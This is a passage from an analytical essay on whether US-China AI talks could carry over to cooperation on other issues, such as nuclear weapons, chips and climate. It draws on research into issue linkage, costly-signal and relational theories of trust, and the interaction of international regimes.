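It is hard to tell whether linkage works because governments publish the treaties they sign but seldom record the ones they fail to sign. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) searched histories of European diplomacy for failed negotiations over military alliances. He compared them with successful ones, checking whether anyone had offered trade cooperation as part of the deal. In 1816, for example, Britain said it would help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies if Spain opened them to trade, and Spain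 refused.

Poast compared each negotiation that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, matching them on factors such as military strength, geography and the number of states involved. Between 1860 and 1945, trade offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have overlooked offers made in failed negotiations, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for this, he estimated the effect at no more than 23 percentage points.

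The evidence behind these figures is limited. Poast's full collection covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed and only 12 included a trade offer. Some of those 12 took place before 1860, so the main estimate depends on fewer than a dozen offers. Negotiators may also have raised trade when they were already close to a deal, and matching on geography or army size would not reveal that. George Downs and his colleagues had similarly suspected that, in treaties generally, governments add issues when they are likely to agree anyway.

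For 1815 to 1859, Poast found that trade offers *lowered* the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warned that the sample was very small. He attributes this to European governments not yet placing much value on free trade, which became an accepted tool of diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860. If he is right, a government gains little by offering something the other does not want.

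*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) also tests whether linkage helps governments keep their word. It looks at buffer states, which lie between two rivals and have trouble finding allies who will stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. This fits the theory of pooled enforcement, though allies may have given trade terms to the buffer states they already most wanted to protect.

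Farm trade provides more recent evidence. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 and found that both were more likely to open their farm markets when the rules of the negotiation tied agriculture to industrial goods. Davis attributes this to domestic politics. When manufacturers would lose export opportunities if the agricultural talks failed, they lobby for the whole deal and counter the farmers' lobbying. Poast objects that Davis measured the setting of the negotiations rather than the offers themselves. Davis's mechanism is still important for the AI talks, because a package can succeed by creating supporters at home as well as by satisfying the other government.

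McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls interests *offsetting* when each government cares most about a different issue in the package, as A and B do in the first table. She coded interviews with the representatives of EU member states and found that negotiators with offsetting interests were more likely to bargain cooperatively. They could do so even when they wanted opposite things on every issue. In her model, they are also more willing to be honest about what they want, because a negotiator who hides her priorities may miss the trade.

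All of this evidence comes from governments that were allies, were trying to become allies or shared institutions. They could expect to deal with each other for a long time, and they didn't have to worry that traded goods such as cheese or cars would help the other side win a war. The United States and China do have to worry about this with advanced chips, so the findings probably overstate what linkage can do for them.

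### Evidence from experiments and markets

Montez and colleagues tested pooled enforcement by having subjects play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time, one with a stronger temptation to cheat than the other. Some played both games with the same partner, and others had a different partner in each. Only people with the same partner could punish cheating in one game by retaliating in both.

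People who had the same partner in both games linked them, as expected under the theory, but did not cooperate more on average. They were more likely to cooperate in both games and also more likely to cheat in both. A second experiment, designed to make linking more useful, also produced no overall increase in cooperation. *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, calls linkage a double-edged sword.

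Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, obtained a result less favourable to linking issues in an experiment with 316 students in Britain. In their computer model, simulated players who met the same partner in two games learned to cooperate more than those who played a single game. The students cooperated less when they had two games to play, whether with one partner or two. Part of the reason may be that two games are harder to keep track of than one. Montez and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for comparing one game with two, because this cannot separate the effect of linking from the effect of a more complicated task. Governments have staff to keep track of issues, but they also have many more than two.

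Earlier experiments on companies had mixed results. Several found that contact in more than one market helped rivals cooperate, one found no effect, and one found that it hurt cooperation. Studies of real industries such as airlines have often found higher prices where the same companies meet in many markets. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, estimated how much this contact could affect competition between the two leading sellers of hummus and instant coffee in Israel, and found that the potential effect was small. They think this may be partly because the two companies did not each have an advantage in a different product.

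The experiments are a poor guide to how much American and Chinese officials would cooperate, since students play for small sums and do not answer to a legislature. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that people who can use one issue to enforce cooperation on another will use that power well.

### Why governments may refuse to link

Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that Tollison, Willett and Sebenius, who developed the idea of linking issues, all stressed that larger packages take more work to negotiate. Officials have to learn more, consult more ministries and work out how each concession affects the others. A negotiator who understands tariffs may not know which steps in a nuclear launch a machine can safely perform, and the experts who do may not want a trade ministry to bargain over those steps.

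Linkage also makes *hold-up* possible. Once a government has made changes that it cannot easily undo, its partner can demand more for continuing to honour the deal. Suppose the United States came to rely on Chinese warnings of AI incidents and dropped some other precaution. Beijing could then threaten to withhold the warnings unless Washington relaxed export controls. A government that foresees this may refuse a deal that would have benefited it.

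James Morrow argued in 1992 that an offer to link issues in a crisis can look like a sign of weakness. If a government offers to give way on one issue in return for a concession on another, its rival may conclude that it is unwilling to fight for what it wants, and hold out for more. Linkage offers are rare in Poast's alliance data, which fits this argument, but they may be rare simply because such packages are hard to put together. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) shows that a second issue can sometimes help. A government can sometimes show which of the two issues matters more to it without sacrificing anything, and can even make its rival think it more likely to fight for both. Whether this works depends on how likely it seems that the threatened government will give way on one issue, both or neither.

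A president's personal interests can also determine which issues get linked. In *Entangling Alliances*, Musgrave (2010) studied Richard Nixon's efforts to limit imports of Asian textiles between 1969 and 1972. Nixon persuaded Japan to restrict its exports by linking the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. He had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea but resisted all pressure to use it. In Musgrave's model, a president who controls the agenda can build packages that both Congress and a foreign government will accept, and choose the one that suits him best. Musgrave concludes that the power to keep issues separate may matter more to a president than the power to link them.

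### Chips, minerals and tariffs

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing for the United States to offer. China complained about American export controls at the Geneva meeting in 2024, but the Biden administration treated the controls as a matter of national security and refused to bargain over them.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. In July, Nvidia said it expected to resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said the H20 was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, and Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip".

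Within weeks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. They may have been bargaining for something better, or they may have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. If Beijing did not much want the H20, the chip was a weak offer, much like free trade before 1860.

The two governments made a clearer exchange in South Korea in October 2025. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths for the same period. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, and announced that the US government would receive a quarter of the revenue. He announced no Chinese concession in return.

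The main explicit linkage in 2026 has been Beijing's offer to buy farm goods in exchange for tariff cuts. In November Beijing extended its suspension of an additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods, but only for two months, and kept another 10 per cent in place, according to VOA. A short extension lets Beijing return to the bargain soon with its leverage intact. The same VOA report describes the plans for the AI dialogue but mentions no such condition.

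Washington and Beijing are therefore used to linking issues, and they have included chip controls in bargains over minerals. A bargain over AI safety or nuclear weapons would be different. In theory, each country seems to have something the other wants. China wants computing power, while the United States wants to know more about Chinese nuclear forces and would like early warning of AI accidents. Washington could relax some chip controls in exchange for notice of Chinese missile launches.

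Such a trade would face two problems that a trade in soybeans does not. Chips that help China's armed forces harm the United States, so the concession becomes more harmful to the United States as it becomes more valuable to China. The two governments would also keep their sides of the bargain at different times. China could stop sending notices whenever it liked, but the United States could not take back chips that it had already sold. Shipping the chips in small batches, each conditional on continued notices, would reduce this risk, but it would also give both governments regular occasions to threaten to stop.

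Bessent, who handles both AI and trade, could propose a package that relaxes chip controls in exchange for a Chinese promise, but Congress might not accept it. VOA notes that Congress can complicate the administration's policy through hearings, investigations and oversight, and such a deal would be an obvious subject for all three.

### When a bargain counts as carry-over

If bargaining theorists are right, AI talks affect cooperation on other issues only where someone explicitly makes a trade between them. Both governments have to know the terms, even if the public doesn't. In 1962 the United States promised to remove its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and the promise stayed secret for years. A threat to end one agreement if the other side breaks another must also be communicated, because it cannot influence Beijing unless Beijing knows about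 it.

Evidence of such a trade could be a clause that makes one agreement lapse if the other does, or negotiators' accounts of what each side gave and received. Signing two agreements at the same summit is not enough. The evidence would be stronger still if a government accepted something in the package that it had refused when the issue was negotiated separately. For example, if China had rejected launch notices for years and then accepted them on the day the United States relaxed a chip control, linkage would be the natural explanation.

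Bargaining theorists give technical closeness between issues much less weight than neofunctionalists do. They would expect AI cooperation to spread to whichever issue one government badly wants a concession on and the other can easily give one, and that could be climate. If the AI talks improved nuclear or biological cooperation without either government asking for anything in return, something other than a bargain must have caused the improvement.

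## Two views of trust: an estimate of motives, or a bond between people

Some people expect the AI talks to help elsewhere because they hope the two governments will come to trust each other, not because of technical necessity or a bargain. Sun (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a lack of strategic trust complicates talks on nuclear weapons, and that a dialogue on the ethics and law of AI could help build trust.

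Whether trust from one set of talks helps in another depends on what trust is. Rationalists think it is an estimate of the other side's motives. The other view is that it is a bond between particular people.

### Small steps and costly signals

Two peaceful governments can frighten each other into an arms race. Each arms to protect itself, takes the other's weapons as proof of bad intentions, and arms again. Scholars call this the *security dilemma*. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would make a small conciliatory move without waiting for an agreement, and invite the other to respond. It would make a bolder move if the other side responded, and otherwise continue with limited gestures that left its own defences intact.

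Osgood's plan depends on the rival recognising a gesture as sincere. But governments often take an enemy's gesture as a trick or a sign of weakness, a habit that the political scientist Ole Holsti called an "inherent bad faith model".

Rewarding a rival's cooperation can also make its motives harder to judge. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which a government that strictly rewards cooperation gives even a hostile rival a reason to cooperate. The cooperation is useful while it lasts, but it is weaker evidence of good intentions. Similarly, the pooled threats that bargaining theorists recommend may make both governments keep their commitments, but each would then learn little about the other's aims from its compliance.

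Andrew Kydd developed the rationalist account in an article in 2000 and a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, in 2005. He defined trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting you. In his model this belief is a probability, and a state is trustworthy if it really has that preference. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with these payoffs:

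| Outcome for a state | If it is trustworthy | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

In a single exchange, a hostile state always does better by refusing to cooperate. A trustworthy state should cooperate only if its trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the other state being trustworthy, is at least 0.5. Two trustworthy states with trust of 0.3 would both hold back, because cooperating is worth −0.1 on average and holding back is worth 0.3.

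Kydd solves this by adding an earlier exchange with different stakes. Suppose its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, and trust is again 0.3. A hostile state that pretends to be trustworthy loses α in the first exchange, whatever the other side does, but gains a 30 per cent chance of exploiting a trustworthy partner in the second. That chance is worth 0.6, so the state will pretend if α is below 0.6.

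A trustworthy state loses only 0.4α on average by cooperating first, because it would rather cooperate with a trustworthy partner than exploit one. Its possible reward, a 30 per cent chance of mutual cooperation later, is also worth 0.6, so it will take the risk if α is at most 1.5. When α is between 0.6 and 1.5, trustworthy states cooperate and hostile ones do not, so each state learns from the first exchange whether the other is trustworthy. Sending a costly signal therefore mostly means accepting a risk of loss, and a state that meets a trustworthy partner may lose nothing.

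Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, doubt this because they believe a gesture will nearly always be either so safe that a hostile state would make it too, or so dangerous that nobody would make it. The calculation supports Kydd in principle, but it also shows why the realists may be right in practice. If trust is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first step works only when α is between 0.2 and 0.25, so governments that deeply distrust each other would have to judge the stakes almost perfectly.

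### How much one issue reveals about another

Kydd's model has a single level of trust between two states. Seeing whether trust carries over between AI and nuclear weapons requires a separate estimate of trust for each. The following numbers are invented.

If 30 of 100 possible rivals are trustworthy on AI, a government that doesn't know which one it faces has trust of 0.3. Suppose 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones would make an easy gesture, such as a speech about AI safety. The gesture would then come from 27 trustworthy rivals and 42 untrustworthy ones, so seeing it raises trust to 27/69, or 0.39. If the rival instead made a gesture that required a real sacrifice, which 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals but only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones would make, it would be one of 27 trustworthy rivals or 7 untrustworthy ones. Trust would rise from 0.3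 to 27/34, or 0.79.

Suppose also that a rival trustworthy on AI has a 0.6 probability of being trustworthy on nuclear weapons, and that one untrustworthy on AI has a 0.2 probability. Nuclear trust then starts at 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.32.

| | Before any gesture | After a cheap gesture | After a costly gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust on AI | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Trust on nuclear weapons | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

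Nuclear trust rises by only 0.4 times as much as trust on AI, because the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.2, differ by 0.4. If they were equal, even the most convincing gesture on AI would not change nuclear trust.

The size of this gap depends on what the gesture reveals. A government may share a warning about a dangerous model because it fears losing control of its own models. That interest in AI safety is compatible with wanting a larger nuclear arsenal. But if it gave up an AI system that would help it win a war, it would reveal something about its general aims, and the gap would be wider.

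The philosopher Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. A patient may trust a surgeon to operate on her heart but not to look after her savings. Hardin thought that A's trust usually rests on a belief that B has an interest in taking A's interests seriously, often because B wants the relationship to continue. On this view, Washington and Beijing have no general stock of trust that the AI talks could add to. Each government needs reasons to trust the other on each matter, though a wish to preserve the relationship could supply reasons on several matters at once.

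Even a rise to 0.52 might not be enough. It just passes the 0.5 threshold from the payoffs above, but a state may lose far more by misplacing its trust in a nuclear agreement than in an AI agreement. If a trustworthy state lost 3 points instead of 1 when exploited, it would need trust of 0.75 before it cooperated.

Trust can also fall. If the rival had the chance to make the costly gesture and did not, trust on AI would drop from 0.30 to 0.05, and nuclear trust from 0.32 to 0.22. An incident channel lets each government reassure the other, but if one stays silent about an accident that the other discovers anyway, the loss of trust could extend beyond AI.

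### Kydd's model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model by having 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play it as a game for money. In each game, they told players their own type, trustworthy or hostile, and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice those in the second. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and played again.

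Cooperation was a more reliable sign of trustworthiness when the first-round stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd had predicted.

But they cooperated far less often than he predicted. Even when players began with high trust, at most 54 per cent of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round. When they began with low trust, a one-third chance of a trustworthy partner (close to the 0.3 in the example above), 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

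Some players were too pessimistic. Among trustworthy players for whom cooperating first was the better bet, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, while those who cooperated were right 79 per cent of the time. Experienced officials might judge better than students, but the students knew the exact payoffs and odds, which no government does.

### Trust as a bond

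The philosopher Martin Hollis objected to deriving trust from self-interest. He argued that a person who cares only about his own gain will exploit others whenever he can profit from it, so nobody could safely rely on him. Wheeler (2008) considers this a powerful criticism of Kydd. Kydd can partly answer it, because the trustworthy states in his model gain more from mutual cooperation than from exploitation, but their good behaviour still depends on those payoffs not changing.

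Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, offered an alternative in his 2018 book *Trusting Enemies*. He starts with leaders who can see that an enemy may be acting out of fear, and that they may have caused that fear. When such leaders meet in person, they pick up cues about each other's sincerity. They may then come to see each other as human beings with compatible interests, and to care about each other's security. In the strongest form of this bond, they stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Wheeler thinks that only then can they reliably interpret conciliatory acts by the other's state, whereas Kydd thinks such acts create the trust.

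Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and recognised Israel in front of its parliament, at great political risk. In *Roundtable XI-4*, Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debated with Wheeler what this visit showed. Wheeler maintained that Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not take it as proof of peaceful intent, because how costly a gesture seems depends on who is judging it. Janice Gross Stein replied that most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat correctly, although he and Begin disliked each other intensely. The two countries then bargained hard, with American help, and reached a peace that has lasted. Stein's reading damages Wheeler's argument, because it means that enemies can make a durable peace without any bond between their leaders. Of the three cases in Wheeler's book, only the one between American and Soviet leaders produced both bonded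 trust and an agreement.

In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018), Wheeler's collaborator Marcus Holmes drew on neuroscience to argue that meeting in person might matter because people read intentions from faces, voices and gestures, which letters and cables leave out. But leaders can misread these cues. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain privately described him as a man who would keep his word. Wheeler and Holmes also allow for *fake bonding*, in which a leader pretends to feel a connection to make the other less wary.

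They have since borrowed conditions for bonding from the sociologist Randall Collins: people must be in the same place, exclude outsiders, focus on the same thing and share a mood. A small working group of AI specialists could meet these conditions at least as well as two presidents surrounded by cameras.

In *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012), Brian Rathbun looks at the character of the people involved, distinguishing *generalized* trust, a belief that people are mostly trustworthy, from *particularized* trust, which extends only to one's own group. Leaders with generalized trust are more willing to make commitments to other countries before those countries have proved themselves. The effects of this disposition could be mistaken for trust carrying over from one issue to another. A president who trusts people in general may sign agreements on AI, pandemics and missiles for that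 reason, without the AI agreement having caused the others.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Both schools cite the end of the Cold War as evidence. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and soon paused Soviet nuclear tests. American officials dismissed the pause, which was easy to reverse, as propaganda. His later concessions were harder to dismiss. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev also withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut half a million troops and bring six tank divisions home from eastern Europe, and in 1989 he let the region's communist governments fall.

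Kydd sees the Soviet decisions to give up tanks and leave eastern Europe as costly signals, because a leader who planned to attack western Europe would have needed both the tanks and the territory. The signals also carried over from one issue to another. Leaving eastern Europe was not a nuclear concession, but it revealed general Soviet aims, so Americans could learn something from it about what Soviet nuclear weapons were for.

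Wheeler puts more weight on the meetings between Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan, which began in Geneva in November 1985, before any of these larger concessions. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had long wanted to get a Soviet leader alone in a room and convince him that America had no designs on his country. In Wheeler's account, the bond the two leaders formed allowed Reagan to interpret the concessions correctly.

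The meetings came before the concessions, which fits both accounts. The change of president in January 1989 is more informative. George H. W. Bush had been Reagan's vice-president and had seen the missile treaty and the announcement of the troop cuts, yet he spent his first months in office reviewing policy towards Moscow. He had not inherited Reagan's bond with Gorbachev, and Gorbachev's acts had not been enough to convince him, as they should have been if costly signals could establish trust on their own.

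Bush came back from his first summit with Gorbachev, at Malta in December 1989, with a good opinion of him. The Berlin Wall had already fallen, so Bush had new evidence of Gorbachev's motives as well as personal contact with him. He still weighed the risks after Malta, and in early 1990 he worried that Gorbachev might break his word not to use force in the Baltic republics. Wheeler accepts that bonding and calculation can exist together, which makes his theory more realistic but harder to distinguish from Kydd's.

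### Lahore and Kargil

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In *I Had Gone to Lahore With a Message of Goodwill*, Wheeler examines the relationship that then developed between their prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif. Their early meetings were no more than polite, but they got on well at a private lunch at the United Nations that September and began to talk by telephone. Officials from the two countries met in October and November but made no progress.

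On 20 February 1999 Vajpayee rode the first bus on a reopened route from India to Lahore, Pakistan. To show that India accepted Pakistan's existence, he became the first Indian prime minister to visit the monument to the 1940 demand for a separate Muslim state. Wheeler calls this a *leap of trust*, a dramatic move meant to break an enemy's assumptions. Osgood's approach would have built up to such a move in small steps.

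For months Pakistan had refused to agree on nuclear safety measures without progress on Kashmir, the territory both countries claim. Within a day and a half, Sharif accepted a vague promise to intensify efforts on Kashmir. The two governments agreed to give notice of ballistic missile tests, keep their moratorium on nuclear tests and work on measures against accidental or unauthorised use. The personal relationship had helped to undo a negative linkage that officials had been unable to undo.

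Pakistan's army was meanwhile preparing an operation in the mountains near Kargil. In early May, India discovered that Pakistani forces had crossed the line dividing Kashmir, and the two countries fought a war that risked nuclear escalation. India's trust had made it more vulnerable. After Lahore, it had cut back surveillance flights near the line and played down reports of Pakistani military activity.

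Accounts differ on how much Sharif knew about the operation. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, claimed he had briefed Sharif before the Lahore summit and again in March. Niaz Naik, a Pakistani go-between, said Sharif knew nothing until late April. Sharif later said Musharraf had not given him the full picture. Wheeler thought it most likely that Sharif had approved the operation without knowing its scale. He concluded in "India–Pakistan, 1998–1999", a chapter of *Trusting Enemies*, that Sharif had betrayed Vajpayee's trust, though with mitigating reasons.

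If Sharif knew about the Kargil operation when they met, Vajpayee misjudged him in person. If Sharif did not know, Vajpayee judged him correctly, but that did not help because the generals felt no bond with anyone in Delhi. Wheeler calls this second danger *capacity vulnerability*, meaning that a sincere leader may still be unable to keep his promises. An Indian official said during the war that India had given Sharif no concession on Kashmir to show to a sceptical army. A concession might have helped him, but it might also have encouraged the generals if they still hoped to take territory by force.

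Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October. When he and Vajpayee met in the Indian city of Agra in July 2001, they talked for hours and were cordial, but they remained divided over Kashmir and issued no final declaration. The warmth between the leaders at Lahore had not carried over to Sharif's successor, but some of the written commitments made there survived. In 2005 the two countries turned their promise to give notice of missile tests into a formal agreement.

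### Across issues or across successors

A bond between leaders should carry over easily from one issue to another. Vajpayee trusted Sharif as a person, so his trust applied to both missiles and Kashmir, at least on matters Sharif controlled. But that trust should end when either leader leaves office. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who also took part in the debate with Jervis and colleagues, pointed out that neither Wheeler nor anyone else had shown how a bond spreads from two leaders to their governments and peoples. Wheeler agreed that the problem was unsolved.

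An estimate of motives, by contrast, should carry over to another issue only as far as the evidence bears on both. But the evidence can outlast the people who gathered it, because a new president can read in the files that a missile was destroyed. Successors inherit an estimate less easily when they think the motives belonged to the other side's leader and not to his state. Much of the American uncertainty in 1989 was about whether Gorbachev would stay in power.

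The evidence slightly favours the relational view on both counts. At Lahore, personal trust extended to two issues within a weekend, but it was gone by the Agra summit. Bush did not inherit Reagan's confidence. But these cases come from a few famous summits, which scholars study because something dramatic happened. A leader who already wants a breakthrough on several issues may also cultivate a friendship to help achieve it.

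If trust between the United States and China is mainly a bond between Trump and Xi, its effects should appear in whatever the two men decide themselves, and fade after Trump's term ends in January 2029. Progress on AI by technical officials would then matter little. If trust is an estimate of the other side's motives, those officials matter much more, because they can arrange the acts that change the estimate. The effects should be strongest where AI is closest to general military aims, and they could survive a new president.

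### Costly signals in the AI talks

Many advisers would start with easier subjects. Sun recommends taking less sensitive ones first, and in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says quick results in farm trade could "build more mutual trust". This may be good diplomacy, since easy successes keep people talking. By Kydd's reasoning, though, each side learns very little about the other from them, because even a hostile government would buy soybeans.

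Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information that government AI testing institutes could share with their counterparts abroad. Sharing testing standards and definitions of an AI incident carries little risk. Test results for unreleased models, access to those models and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies are much more sensitive, because leaks could help competitors or criminals, and companies might stop cooperating with their own government's institute. Thurnherr would not share this material by default even within an international network of such institutes, so sharing it with a rival country would be a serious step.

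The table applies Kydd's test to some of these acts.

| Act | What a hostile government would lose | How it could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing standards | Almost nothing | It has no need to |
| Report a serious incident early | Secrecy about a weakness, and time to exploit or hide the failure | Report small incidents and conceal large ones |
| Share test results before a model's release | Surprise about what the model can do | Share results for civilian models only |
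| Admit the other side's evaluators | Control over what they find, and perhaps trade secrets | Give them a weaker version to test |

So far, the measures Bessent has described, an exchange of best practices and a line for reporting incidents, belong mostly in the first row. Early incident reports look like the best next step, because a government can make them without handing over a model. They would be convincing only if they contained information that the other side could not have discovered anyway and might use against the sender. Washington would learn little, for example, from a Chinese report of an accident already in the newspapers.

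Access for evaluators would reveal more, but American companies own the most advanced American models and may refuse. Beijing could not tell whether a refusal reflected the government's hostility or a company's caution. Suppose, in the earlier example, that company objections meant only 30 per cent of trustworthy governments could grant access, while 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones still did. Access would then raise trust to 0.56 instead of 0.79.

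Neither act would reveal much about nuclear intentions if it concerned only civilian AI, because both governments have reasons to prevent accidents at their own companies. A report of a failure in a military system would be more relevant to nuclear trust, but even a trustworthy government would find it much more dangerous to send.

### What the leaders' meetings show

In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend", spoke of their "very special relationship" and told him, according to The Straits Times, that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. This is a purely relational view of trust, in which the assurance lasts only while both men are in power. Trump had similarly claimed a "very special bond" with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, in June 2018. He cancelled military exercises that Kim considered threatening, and Kim refrained from nuclear and long-range missile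 tests. Their second summit still failed in February 2019, and North Korea resumed testing short-range missiles that May.

Trump and Xi have met three times in a year, so they have had the personal contact that Holmes and Wheeler think is necessary to form a bond. The public record cannot show whether they have formed one, are pretending to have one, or find cordiality useful. Historians would need private notes, letters or memoirs to tell, along with evidence that the two men had stopped guarding against each other.

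Their governments certainly have not. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reports. Either the presidents' warmth had not influenced the department, or Trump saw no conflict between that warmth and the restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington to test the leaders' goodwill. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that concrete action was key to keeping up the momentum, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan. Kydd would agree with Xi about action, but a plan is weak evidence of motives, because a government can easily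 agree to one without intending to carry it out.

People who have spent years in unofficial talks on AI make a more modest claim. R. David Edelman, a former American official, has taken part for seven years in a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The United States and China both fear an accidental conflict and AI in the hands of terrorists. His colleague Ryan Hass added that several meetings had seemed to achieve nothing before progress came suddenly.

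Edelman's account suggests that two rivals can work together on AI for years without trusting each other, though he helps to run the dialogue he describes, and his Chinese counterparts might describe it differently. Hardin might have called this a limited kind of trust, since each side relies on the other's interest in avoiding disaster. But an interest in keeping AI away from terrorists gives neither government a reason to believe the other's promises on carbon emissions or warhead numbers.

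## The view that rules and institutions affect one another

The international agreement to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer also slowed climate change, because many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. But manufacturers replaced some of them with other gases that also warm the planet. Neither effect depended on a bargain or on trust. Scholars of regime interaction study connections like these, which arise from rules, data and physical effects rather than from the relationship between two countries.

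### Four ways one agreement can affect another

In *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*, Oberthür and Gehring (2006) call the institution where the influence begins the *source* and the one it reaches the *target*. Two agreements can cover related subjects for decades without affecting each other, so anyone who claims an interaction has to identify the rule or decision it began with, what changed in the target, and the path between them. Oberthür and Gehring describe four such paths.

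In *cognitive interaction*, people working under one agreement take knowledge or ideas from another. For example, the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change used the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a model for dealing with governments that broke their commitments. Members of one agreement can also ask another organisation for help. The governments that restrict trade in endangered species under a 1973 convention asked the World Customs Organization to adapt its customs codes, which made the restrictions easier to enforce. Ideas can be borrowed even when the two agreements have different members and subjects, and either governments or campaigners can pass them on.

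*Interaction through commitment* requires two agreements to share some members and subjects. A promise a government has made under one agreement changes what it will accept under the other. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate against imported goods, so they find it harder to agree on trade sanctions to enforce environmental agreements. An earlier commitment can also make a later one easier. Several regional groups banned trade in hazardous waste before the members of the global Basel Convention did, and governments that had accepted a regional ban had less to lose from a global one.

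*Behavioural interaction* happens outside negotiations. Rules under one agreement change what companies, citizens or governments do, which helps or hinders another agreement, as when manufacturers switched to different gases. The European Union (EU) once paid for development projects that undermined its own law protecting natural habitats. It later rewrote the funding rules to encourage compliance with that law.

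In *impact-level interaction*, the condition one agreement is meant to improve directly affects the condition another is meant to improve. Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, give the example of world trade rules, which promote economic growth. Growth increases international transport, which adds to greenhouse gas emissions. New technology could one day break this connection.

### Evidence from environmental agreements

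Between 2000 and 2003, Oberthür, Gehring and their colleagues examined eleven institutions, six of them international and five EU environmental laws. They found 163 significant cases in which one of the eleven affected another institution or was affected by one. About half worked through behaviour and about 40 per cent through commitments. Cognitive interaction was rare, though the researchers may have missed some cases, since people don't always record where they got an idea. They left out impact-level interaction because it is hard to trace.

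A clear majority of the cases helped the target institution, and only about a quarter harmed it. Earlier studies had concentrated on conflicts and given a gloomier impression. But the result depended heavily on whether the two institutions belonged to the same policy field. More than 80 per cent of cases were helpful when both institutions dealt with the environment, while most were harmful when one belonged to another field, such as trade. Institutions in different fields often have different aims and supporters.

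AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate are separate policy fields. If the same pattern held among them, an AI agreement that affected the others would hinder them more often than it helped. Oberthür and Gehring don't make this claim, and they warn that their sample is not statistically representative even of environmental governance. They do expect disruption to be more prominent in competitive fields such as security. The researchers chose institutions they expected to interact, and counted a case only if one institution had affected another. Their figures therefore cannot show how often cooperation on one subject has no effect on another.

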